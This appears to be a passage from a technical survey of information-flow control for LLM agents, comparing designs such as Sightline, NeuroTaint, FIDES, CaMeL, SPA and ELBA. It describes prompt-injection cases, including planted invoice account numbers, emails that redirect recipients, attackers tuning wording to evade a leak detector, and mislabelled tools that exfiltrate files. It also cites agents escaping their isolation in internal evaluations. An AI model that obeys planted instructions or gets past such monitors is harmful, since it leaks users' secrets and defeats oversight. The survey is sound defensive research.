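A small change to a document may have no effect even when the answer depends on the document. Suppose an assistant reads Bank A's loan file and answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. The matrix M contains the factor p(1 − p), which measures how much a slight push towards either answer would change the probabilities. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.000001 when p is 0.999999, so the measured flow approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

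Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Sightline* and give a minimal example. A document supplies a single number u, and the model prefers "yes" to "no" by 20u on its internal scale. The model is almost certain to answer "yes" if u is 1 and "no" if u is −1, so the document completely determines the answer. But when u is 1, the effect of nudging it is only about 4 in 100 million, so a test based on small changes finds practically no influence.

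If Carla did not know which value the document contained, and both were equally likely, she would learn almost one bit from the answer. GIF's theorem still holds here, because it bounds what the answer reveals about a tiny change to the file, which is close to nothing. But confidentiality depends on what the answer would have been if the file had been a different one.

Such answers are common. Xu and colleagues found that in one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B, an open model, gave on average less than 1% of the probability to tokens other than its first choice. Classifications, scores and approvals will often be answers of this kind, and programs act on them.

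The same limit applies to a result that Štorek and colleagues present as an advantage. An agent rewrites private notes as a public comment that mentions a neighbour's name but not his street address. GIF assigns the address a flow of zero, whereas the attention weights in the model's last layer give it 9%. The zero means that slight variations of the address would leave the comment unchanged, but an entirely different address might still change it.

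Removing a whole document is a larger change, and it does detect a file that decides a confident answer. It fails when the same information appears twice. If Bank A's lending plans are in both the loan file and an email, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. Testing each separately would suggest that neither mattered, although the answer depends on the information they share. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, removal distinguished used passages from unused ones with a score of 93–97%, where guessing gives 50%. After they inserted two extra copies of the used passage, the score fell to 54–69%.

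Permissive propagation also works by removal, but duplicates do not harm it in this way. If the email has a less restrictive label than the file, the software can regenerate the answer from the email alone, and the new answer can correctly carry the email's label. Duplication is dangerous when a system drops labels but keeps the original answer.

### Reading attention and calibrating the misses

Sightline, Xu and colleagues' tool, keeps the original answer. It relies on the fact that, in most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. Small changes to text that no later position attends to therefore cannot affect the output. The researchers also prove that a passage's influence is bounded by the attention it receives along every route to the output.

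Attention alone does not give a reliable label for an output. A head can attend strongly to a passage and pass on nothing, or another head can cancel its contribution. A passage that receives almost no attention can still matter, because different content in the same place would have drawn more. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a passage about two billionths of its attention, although changing the passage would reverse the output. They compare this with an implicit flow through a branch that a program did not take.

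Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use. For each input, it records three statistics from every attention head (3,456 numbers for Qwen3-8B), and a simple statistical model combines them into one score. Averaging the heads in each layer made the results much worse, which may explain why attention did poorly in the GIF experiments and well here.

In the examples, an input counts as used, or *reaches* the output, if the output visibly reflects its content. This includes copying, translating or summarizing the content, or using it to determine a decision, a calculated value or the format. The definition comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which language models labeled each input and output directly. In the paper's taint-tracking tests, this method achieved an F1 score, a combined measure of misses and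 false alarms, of 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for passing on every label. But it requires further model calls for every input, which Sightline replaces with one pass through an open model.

To set the threshold, the researchers take one input from each of n families of software projects, always one that reached the output, and sort the inputs by score. If n is 999 and the acceptable miss rate is 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new case drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most 10/1,000. The method works for any score, but a poor score makes the threshold so low that few unused inputs can be cleared.

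Xu and colleagues applied this calibration to several methods, using prompts from 2,103 project families. The table shows the percentage of unused inputs that each method cleared while missing about 1% of the used ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| RTBAS's attention screener | 29.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
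| Removing each input in turn | 14.1 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| GIF, over 32 output tokens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

GIF does badly because, as described above, many inputs that determine a confident answer score close to zero, so the threshold has to be below nearly all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, since its designers use GIF to rank passages for a judge, not to clear inputs automatically.

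Sightline removes only about 5–9% of all labels, because just 12–14% of the inputs in these prompts were unused. The conservative rule was correct for the other inputs, since programmers seldom put text into a prompt for no reason. An assistant that collects search results over a long conversation could benefit more. In a test on AgentDojo with a 5% target for misses, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels.

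The evidence that Sightline finds real flows is fairly good. Language models supplied the reference labels and invented the values in the prompts, so errors in either could favour one method. As a separate check, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts and looked for exact copies in the outputs. Sightline reported all 476 of these flows. However, copied text is the easiest case, and the evidence for harder cases still depends on the models' labels.

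### When someone chooses the inputs

The 1% is an average that holds if the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It is not a limit for any particular document or for documents written to evade detection.

Sightline can use an open model to analyze a closed model's calls, so an attacker with a copy of the tool could privately test many wordings and use the one with the lowest score. In the AgentDojo test, none of the 34 attack calls got past a policy that blocked untrusted data, but those attacks were not written to evade Sightline. No input in the main experiment received as little attention as the constructed example. This suggests that such cases are rare in ordinary use, but they may still be easy to produce on purpose.

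Misses also accumulate without an attacker. If an agent makes 100 calls, each with one labelled input that matters and an independent 1% chance of missing it, the chance of losing at least one label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Later steps then treat the data that lost its label as unrestricted.

A miss under Sightline can leak the secret, because Sightline drops the label from an answer that may contain it. Under permissive propagation, a miss lowers the answer's quality instead, since the model generates the answer without the secret text. A designer could combine the two rules by using Sightline to choose the documents and then generating the answer again from those alone. An attacker who fooled the selection would gain little except control over which documents the assistant reads. The choice of documents could still reveal something, as it did to Carla.

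The narrower rules may not be worth the trouble for a market briefing that will stay inside one engagement, since the conservative label already permits its use. They matter when an answer has to go somewhere that one of its sources isn't allowed to go. If that source is a secret that an opponent wants, a statistical rule is a poor reason to release the answer. It is more reasonable to use such a rule to sort the cases that a person will review.

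### Tracing influence after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run and reconstructs which sources influenced which actions, including across conversations. It does not decide what to release. When an agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label with it, so the label is still attached if another session retrieves the note days later.

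NeuroTaint first checks each sink for content from a labelled source by looking for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in short pieces of it. If it finds nothing, it tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source in the log with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found no results, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model's verdict is no, NeuroTaint reports the source as a cause.

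NeuroTaint replaces the whole source, which makes it closer to a test of noninterference than a method that makes only small changes. But its judge predicts what the agent would have done, and the judge's stated confidence is not calibrated. NeuroTaint replaces sources one at a time, so it can miss two documents that contain the same instruction, because the agent would still have acted if only one were replaced.

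The same researchers built TaintBench to evaluate NeuroTaint. The benchmark has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, and information from a source influences a sink in half of them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory.

The researchers report a score of 0.522 for FIDES, but this is a weak comparison. Flagging all 400 scenarios would score 0.667. The version of FIDES they tested lost its labels between sessions and flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, so the test does not show how the conservative rule would perform if memory kept its labels. Such a system would catch every flow from a labelled source, but it would also raise more false alarms.

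NeuroTaint works after the fact, so a report about Bank A's file may arrive after the email has been sent. A firm can still use the results to identify which sources and tools need stricter rules. It can also use them to find labels that were lost between sessions, a problem that a monitor limited to the current conversation cannot detect.

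## Agents that keep restricted text away from the planning model

When Ana asks an assistant to send Ben a summary of Bank A's loan file, the part of the assistant that decides which tool to call next does not need the file's text. This part, the *planner*, uses a language model and needs only Ana's request and the fact that the file exists. If the text stays out of the planner's context, the context's label does not rise, and the assistant can go on acting as freely as before. Designers have built agents on this idea since 2023. In these agents, a separate *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the restricted text and only returns a value.

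### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined model to defend against prompt injection. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads emails, web pages or anything else an outsider may have written. The quarantined model reads that text, and an ordinary software controller passes data between the two.

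Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and then get a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. Because this model, which has the tools, handles only the two variable names and never reads the email, an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach it. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

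Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A planted instruction can also make the quarantined model write something that tricks the user, such as a request to paste an encoded copy of private data into a website.

An attacker can also supply a bad value without changing the plan. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in which an attacker has put their own account number. The agent follows the user's plan exactly and pays the attacker. To catch this, the software has to track where each value came from, but Willison's variables carry no labels to record it.

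### Filtering what the planner sees

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, added integrity labels to the split. In their f-secure design, a planner writes one step at a time, and an executor carries out each step with a tool or a fresh model. A security monitor then decides which results the planner may read.

The monitor filters results item by item. In one test, the user asks the agent to read the emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker who wants all the budgets. The planner sees only the colleagues' emails, which are enough to decide. Labels also follow data from one file to another. If the agent appends an outside document to a clinical record, the merged file becomes untrusted,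 and the planner can refer to it but not read it.

Wu and colleagues prove a property they call execution trace non-compromise. Let q be the user's request, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that contain the same trusted items but may differ in everything else. Every sequence of steps π is then equally likely in both cases:

P(π | q, Q₁) = P(π | q, Q₂)

This is probabilistic noninterference applied to trust instead of secrecy, since changing untrusted text does not change the plan. Costa and colleagues object that the working system falls short of the theorem because implicit flows can still affect its plans. The retry rule is one likely route, because the planner writes a new step whenever a step fails, and untrusted data can determine whether it fails.

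Wu and colleagues tested f-secure on InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, with four models available in 2024. No attack succeeded, whereas 1% to 67% succeeded against an ordinary agent. The researchers treated every tool result as untrusted, so the planner read none of them, and the zero success rate follows almost directly from that. The invoice problem remains, because f-secure does not check the trust label of every argument, so a tool can still act on a value that an attacker supplied.

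### CaMeL's program and its policies

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the planner write a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the program uses those values without showing them to the planner. According to *SPA*, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for these records. For example, a payment tool can require that the account number came from a trusted source.

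Such policies can express rules that a comparison of two labels cannot, but the guarantee depends on somebody writing a correct policy for every tool. Another limit, which Kolluri and colleagues point out, is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If the right next step depends on an email, CaMeL's planner cannot read the email to choose it.

### How FIDES hides a result

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES in 2025 to hide text only when reading it would restrict the planner. Every message, tool result and argument has a label with two parts, one for trust and one for permitted readers. A tool can label its result as a whole or field by field. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public.

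If the agent hid no text from the planning model, the context's label would rise as in a Bell–LaPadula session, and each tool call the model requested would carry that label. A policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments before the tool runs. The tool's result takes the join of those labels and the labels on any stored data the tool may have read, then enters the context as the next message.

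FIDES checks the label of each field in a result before adding the result to the context. Let c be the context's label and ℓ the field's label. If ℓ ⊑ c, FIDES adds the field to the context. Otherwise, it stores the field in a variable and adds only the variable's name, so the context's label stays at c. For a list of emails, the planner might receive the dates but only a variable name in place of each email's text.

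The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading the text stored in it. The software then substitutes that text, along with its original label. One call can therefore combine a trusted recipient with an untrusted message, and the tool's policy can set different requirements for each.

If the planner needs the text, it can *inspect* the variable, which adds the text to the context and raises the context's label to the join of the two labels. The planner can instead use a tool called `query_llm` to ask a quarantined model about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels on everything the quarantined model read. The planner can also require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, which limits how much information it can get by inspecting the answer.

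### Trusted action and permitted flow

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues later named trusted action and permitted flow. *Trusted action* allows a call only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted. For a payment, those would include the account number. *Permitted flow* allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers:

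recipients ⊆ readers

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben. Costa and colleagues use a task like this to compare planners. All three emails come from outside and are untrusted. Their reader lists are {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Ben, Carla} and {Ana, Ben, Dev}, so anything based on all three has the label (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}). The messaging tool requires a trusted call, a trusted recipient and a permitted flow.

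| Planner | Call | Label on the call | Context's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | `read_emails(3)` | (Trusted, everyone) | (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) |
| Basic | `send_message(Ben, summary)` | (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | call blocked |
| Variable-passing | `read_emails(3)` | (Trusted, everyone) | (Trusted, everyone) |
| Variable-passing | `inspect(#emails)` | (Trusted, everyone) | (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) |
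| Variable-passing | `send_message(Ben, summary)` | (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}) | call blocked |
| FIDES | `read_emails(3)` | (Trusted, everyone) | (Trusted, everyone) |
| FIDES | `query_llm("Summarize", #emails)` | (Trusted, everyone) | (Trusted, everyone) |
| FIDES | `send_message(Ben, #summary)` | (Trusted, everyone) | call allowed |

The basic planner writes the summary itself, so its context already contains three outsiders' emails when it names Ben as the recipient. Any of those emails could have supplied a different name. The variable-passing planner stores the emails in a variable and could forward them unread. But because it has no quarantined model, it has to read them itself to summarise them, which exposes it to the same risk as the basic planner.

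FIDES has the quarantined model write the summary. In the last call, only the message has the label (Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}), and Ben may read it. An instruction in one of the emails could still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty, but could not cause it to be sent to anyone else. The sequence of calls would also be the same for any three emails, so someone who can see only which tools the assistant used learns nothing about the emails. However, explicit secrecy, the property that Costa and colleagues prove, would allow the sequence of calls to leak information about them.

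Suppose Ana names Carla as the recipient. Carla is not allowed to read the summary, so sending it to her violates the permitted flow policy, but it satisfies the trusted action policy because the planner has read nothing untrusted. Whether the summary is sent depends on how the organisation combines the two policies. Kolluri and colleagues require a tool that sends data to satisfy only one of them, reasoning that a release no outsider could have influenced is probably intended. Similarly, a sample policy from Microsoft for posting to a Teams channel allows the message if the context is trusted, and checks the channel's members only if it is not.

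Under an either-or rule, Carla gets the summary. Hiding the emails kept the context trusted, so the rule did not require a secrecy check. The system treats the release as Ana's decision, although she may not have opened the emails and the planner has not. That may be acceptable for Ana's own correspondence, but not for the advisory firm, where she has no right to release Bank A's secrets to Carla even on purpose. There, every tool that sends data should also have to satisfy permitted flow.

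### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks a planner can finish without reading the data. Let D be the possible contents of the mailbox, files and other stores. For each d in D, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. A task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works in every case:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

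Otherwise it is *data-dependent*. Summarising three emails is data-independent, because "read, summarise, send" works for any mailbox.

Checking emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is a data-dependent task, because whether the agent must create an event depends on whether the emails contain a request. The planner therefore has to receive some information from untrusted text, and that information should raise the planner's label.

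FIDES can limit the untrusted information the planner reads to one bit. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a request, requires a yes-or-no answer, and reads it. If the answer is yes, a second query puts the date and participants in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. This technically breaks the trusted-action policy because the answer came from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues would relax the policy here, since a single yes or no can hardly contain an instruction. An outsider can still decide whether an event appears in the calendar, but the user's request gave outsiders that power.

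Other tasks need much more than one bit. If a user asks the agent to complete everything on a to-do list or follow the instructions in a file, the plan has to come from the text, and a short list of possible answers can't cover everything the text might contain. Such tasks are common in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

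### The 2025 tests of FIDES

Costa and colleagues ran their planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against any planner. Variables alone therefore don't stop every attack, because the planner can still inspect a variable and obey instructions it finds there. The absence of successful attacks with the checks on is also partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted.

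The table gives the more informative result, which is how much work each planner could still do under the checks. It lists the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

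With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with o1. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the basic planner lost few tasks by reading everything, while FIDES had trouble using its variables. FIDES did much better on travel with o1, completing 68% of the tasks.

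In some of the remaining failures, the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the checks block the payment once the agent has read the file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or read untrusted text it did not need. The evaluation did not use yes-or-no answers or other restricted types, so it does not show how much they would help with data-dependent tasks.

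### Counting approvals

An unprotected agent completed almost every banking task, while FIDES completed about half. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because the unprotected agent made payments that nobody had approved. In the benchmark, FIDES failed a task as soon as it would have needed approval, whereas the unprotected agent acted as if a person had approved everything in advance. Products in use tend to ask for approval first. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, lets its model read files freely but asks the user to approve most other actions.

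To compare agents on equal terms, Kolluri and colleagues count approvals. Let τᵢ be an agent's run on task i, and v(τᵢ) the number of calls in it that the policy does not allow and a person would have to approve. For n tasks, the *task completion rate at k* is

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 counts only tasks the agent completed without approvals, and TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals. Earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones. A second measure, the *human-in-the-loop load*, is the total number of approvals over all completed tasks. For an agent without label checks, every consequential call counts as one approval.

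Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. FIDES enforces its policies without showing them to the planner, so the planner may inspect a variable and only later have a message blocked as a result. PRUDENTIA's planner receives the label on its context and the policy for each tool. Before it inspects a variable, it is supposed to state why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

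PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to raise the trust label of a variable's contents by *endorsing* them. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but an injected instruction the user overlooks could then lead to several actions without further checks. The researchers decided against a similar option for lowering secrecy labels because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve each message.

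The table gives results from AgentDojo, with completion rates in per cent.

| Model | Agent | No approvals | Unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic with labels | 35.5 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.1 | 69.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
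| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

In the older comparison, FIDES with o3-mini would have appeared 12 points worse than the basic agent, at 50.1% against 62.5%. On equal terms, FIDES is 26 points ahead when no approvals are allowed and about level when approvals are unlimited. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed roughly one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needed about three for every four.

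PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval, 42.5% against 50.3%. Total approvals can also be misleading on their own, because an agent that completes fewer tasks has fewer approvals to count. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost about 4–6 US cents per task, compared with 2–3 cents for FIDES and about one cent or less for the basic agent with labels.

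On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA resisted every attack and needed no approvals. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user only asked for a comment or an upvote, and both tasks are data-independent. Both sets of experiments also depend on the assumption that people approve legitimate actions and reject malicious ones, so they do not measure how often a tired user would approve a malicious one.

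### Fixing the plan, or reading in a branch

*SPA* goes further than FIDES in limiting what reaches the planner. The planner writes one complete plan for each request, and the software checks every flow in it before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the request fails without a second attempt. On AgentDojo, with the small model gpt-5.4-nano, only about four of 949 attacks succeeded even without the label checks, so writing the plan in advance provided nearly all of the measured protection. The checks stopped the remaining attacks but reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mainly because many plans passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input.

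SPA applies the same separation to memory. It stores results with their labels and shows later planners only a description of each result. In tests where later requests built on earlier ones, hiding the stored contents from the planner lowered completion only from 65.9% to 62.5%, with label checks off in both cases.

*APPA* keeps a single planner but lets it open a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the context, reads the untrusted or confidential text, and returns an answer in a restricted form. The software then discards the branch, and the main conversation keeps its old label. A planted instruction can still make the branch return a false answer that fits the form, so the organisation must decide whether to trust such answers. In tests that included simulated company workflows, APPA completed 64–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected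 runs. The lead author works for Archestra, a software vendor.

### Types that carry the policy

CaMeL and FIDES build the two-model split into their architecture. *Language-Based Agent Control*, like LLMbda, gets the same separation from a programming language. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's *type* specifies what kind of result it returns and what it may do while running. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any without the required type.

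Suppose an agent works as a calculator, and its programs must have type integer. A program that deletes files and then returns an integer has a different type, because the type also records file access. The checker rejects it, regardless of what caused the model to write it.

Types can also record where data came from. The researchers' system, ELBA, includes an agent that compiles bibliographies. Its save function accepts only values of a special type, which only the function that fetches records from a publications database can create. The model therefore cannot save an entry it made up. In 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with a search tool.

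ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. A program's type restricts it to LIO's operations. At run time, LIO keeps a floating label and checks each write against it. An agent can start a second agent in an isolated block. The second agent's label rises as it reads, but the first agent receives only a sealed value and keeps its own label. The first agent can pass the sealed value to a messaging function, which checks the label before sending.

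ELBA's arrangement reproduces the two-model pattern, except that the second agent, unlike a quarantined model, keeps its tools and can use them wherever its raised label permits. The researchers prove that any property the type system guarantees for all programs also holds when agents write some of the code. Whether that property protects secrets depends on LIO and on the functions the developer makes available.

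ELBA and CaMeL were compared on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. The systems enforce different policies, so the difference in completed tasks does not come only from their designs.

None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, even without policies, so the researchers simulated a worse case. Whenever an agent read a planted instruction, they replaced its whole prompt with the text it had read, so that it would follow the attacker's instructions. Without policies, 16–42% of attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 735 attempts per model, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. This tests a label system better than the standard benchmark does, because the model's own resistance to attacks cannot explain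 the result.

### Client files are trusted and secret

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP test whether an agent follows a planted instruction. Some of these instructions ask for private data, so blocking them also protects secrets, but that protection comes mostly from the trust label. These benchmarks do not count leaks that happen without an attacker, such as an honest assistant passing Priya's sales figures to Marco.

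The difference matters for Bank A's loan file, which is secret but comes from a source the firm trusts. f-secure has no secrecy labels, so its planner would read the file in full and could email it to anyone. FIDES can hide a field because it is secret or because it is untrusted, but in the 2025 tests the researchers created variables only for untrusted data and left secrecy to the policy checks. PRUDENTIA also used variables only for untrusted data. Neither evaluation measured how many tasks an agent could still complete if it had to hide client files from its planner.

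The evidence for secrecy therefore consists mostly of proofs. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for their labelled loop, and ELBA relies on earlier proofs about LIO. These results assume that the labels are correct and that the policy checks the readers of everything the agent sends.

Separating the models also doesn't widen the audience for the text they produce. Nobody may read the analyst's briefing on Bank A and Bank B, even if a quarantined model writes it. The planner can still book a meeting or send a note based on public sources, because its context stays public.

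## The checks outside the model and the labels they rely on

The designs that keep secrets from the planning model depend on ordinary software to compare labels and stop forbidden actions. Their proofs assume that this software works and the labels are correct. Security engineers call such software a *reference monitor* and have had a standard for judging it since 1972.

### Anderson's three requirements

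Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the reference monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share a computer. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Every access must go through the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise people cannot know that it works in every case.

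Anderson applied this standard to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system acted for the user. The operating system was therefore part of the monitor, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Similarly, if a language model's judgement decides whether text may leave, the model is part of the monitor, and nobody can test it completely.

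*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the policy, the labels and the code that propagates the labels in the part of the system that must work correctly, and treats the model as a possible attacker of that part. In one incident it cites, agents in internal evaluations at OpenAI got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The paper classifies eleven real attacks on AI products. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have. Three attacks exploited a missing check, and two tampered with something the system trusted.

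### What a guarantee about labels assumes

A theorem about labels protects a document only if the document has the right label. Whoever connects the data source usually assigns that label. Microsoft worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to add labels to the results of GitHub's tool server. The server labels files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. This is a sensible guess, but it can be wrong for a particular file. For example, if an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the server will mark it as trusted.

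Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most designs trust the user's own messages, although a user may have copied part of one from a web page. They found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to assign initial labels.

Microsoft built a gateway that adds labels to data from services that supply none. A programmer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that computes its label, and choose a policy. All of this belongs to the trusted part of the system, so a monitor can be hard to verify even if its central comparison takes one line of code.

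The system must also check every route by which data can leave. Microsoft's experimental version of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's own server, so data can still leave through the other tools. Links are also routes, and Microsoft suggests treating a displayed link to an unapproved host as a public channel, which would cover the invisible image in the ChatGPT attack.

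The checks also depend on tools behaving as described. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *SPA* also considers tools whose descriptions are false or whose results are chosen by an attacker. False descriptions matter because Microsoft suggests deriving policies from tools' own annotations. Under one such rule, a tool annotated as read-only and closed to the outside world may run without further checks. A malicious tool could be falsely annotated this way, receive Bank A's file and send it away. SPA instead has the organisation set the highest secrecy label each tool may receive. The organisation also sets a minimum secrecy label for the tool's results, since a tool can return secrets in answer to a harmless request.

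The system also needs a rule for unlabeled data. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. At the time, the framework treated output from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed, meaning that a missing label blocks actions.

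That description is correct for trust but not for secrecy. If a developer connects the loan archive and forgets to label it, Bank A's file counts as public and passes every secrecy check. Only a tool that refuses untrusted content would stop it. The firm can change the default to private, but both banks' files would then carry the same label, because the framework's secrecy labels are ranked as public, private and user identity. To keep the clients apart, the firm needs labels that list readers or name clients, which the paper on FIDES allows and Microsoft's gateway can also handle.

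### One mislabelled file

Suppose the advisory firm has done everything else properly, with separate sessions for each client, a monitor that checks every sink, and trustworthy tools. Ana exports Bank A's loan file to a spreadsheet to reuse the formulas. She saves it in a templates folder, where every file automatically gets the label "all staff". Carla's Bank B session then reads a Bank B file that only Carla may open, and searches for recent lending figures.

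| Step in Carla's session | Spreadsheet labelled {Ana} | Spreadsheet labelled "all staff" |
|---|---|---|
| Search for lending figures | leaves the spreadsheet out | returns the spreadsheet |
| Label on the context | {Carla} | {Carla} |
| Save a note for Bank B | allowed | allowed |
| Contents of the note | Bank B's information only | includes Bank A's lending plans |

The context has the same label in both columns, so the monitor has nothing to detect. The theorems also hold, because noninterference protects only data that Carla may not read, and the spreadsheet's label allows her to read it.

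Correcting the spreadsheet's label a week later does not correct the label on the note or on anything written from the note. The firm would have to find every result that drew on the spreadsheet, which requires a record of sources as well as labels. A tool that traces influence through past runs, such as NeuroTaint, could help with the search.

Labels that are too strict are easier to notice than labels that are too loose. If someone labels a public statement as readable only by Ana, her colleagues lose access to every summary that uses it, and they complain. People seldom complain that they can open too much. A firm that corrects labels only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them less strict over time.

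### The answer as a sink

FIDES checks tool calls that could have consequences but does not check the final reply by default. Skipping that check is reasonable for a personal agent that reads only what its owner is allowed to read.

The advisory firm's assistant serves people with different clearances. If it searches with an account of its own, an answer to Carla may draw on files that only Ana may open. The permitted-flow policy should then apply to the reply as it does to an email:

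viewers ⊆ readers

In a group chat, every member is a viewer. If Ana asks a question in a channel she shares with Ben and Carla, an answer based on Bank A's file must not appear there, even though Ana may read the file.

FIDES also treats the user's requests as public, so if Ana types Bank A's lending plans into her request, the agent could copy them into a web search. SPA gives the request its own label, and any text the planner copies from the request into the plan keeps that label.

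SPA's plans have six kinds of step, and only the *display* step can show the user anything. Before a plan runs, the software works out the label of each item the plan would display. If the display policy forbids an item, the software replaces it with a redaction marker and shows the rest. If the plan contains a forbidden tool call, the software rejects the whole plan. SPA describes one display policy for a whole deployment, so the firm would have to set a separate one for each viewer.

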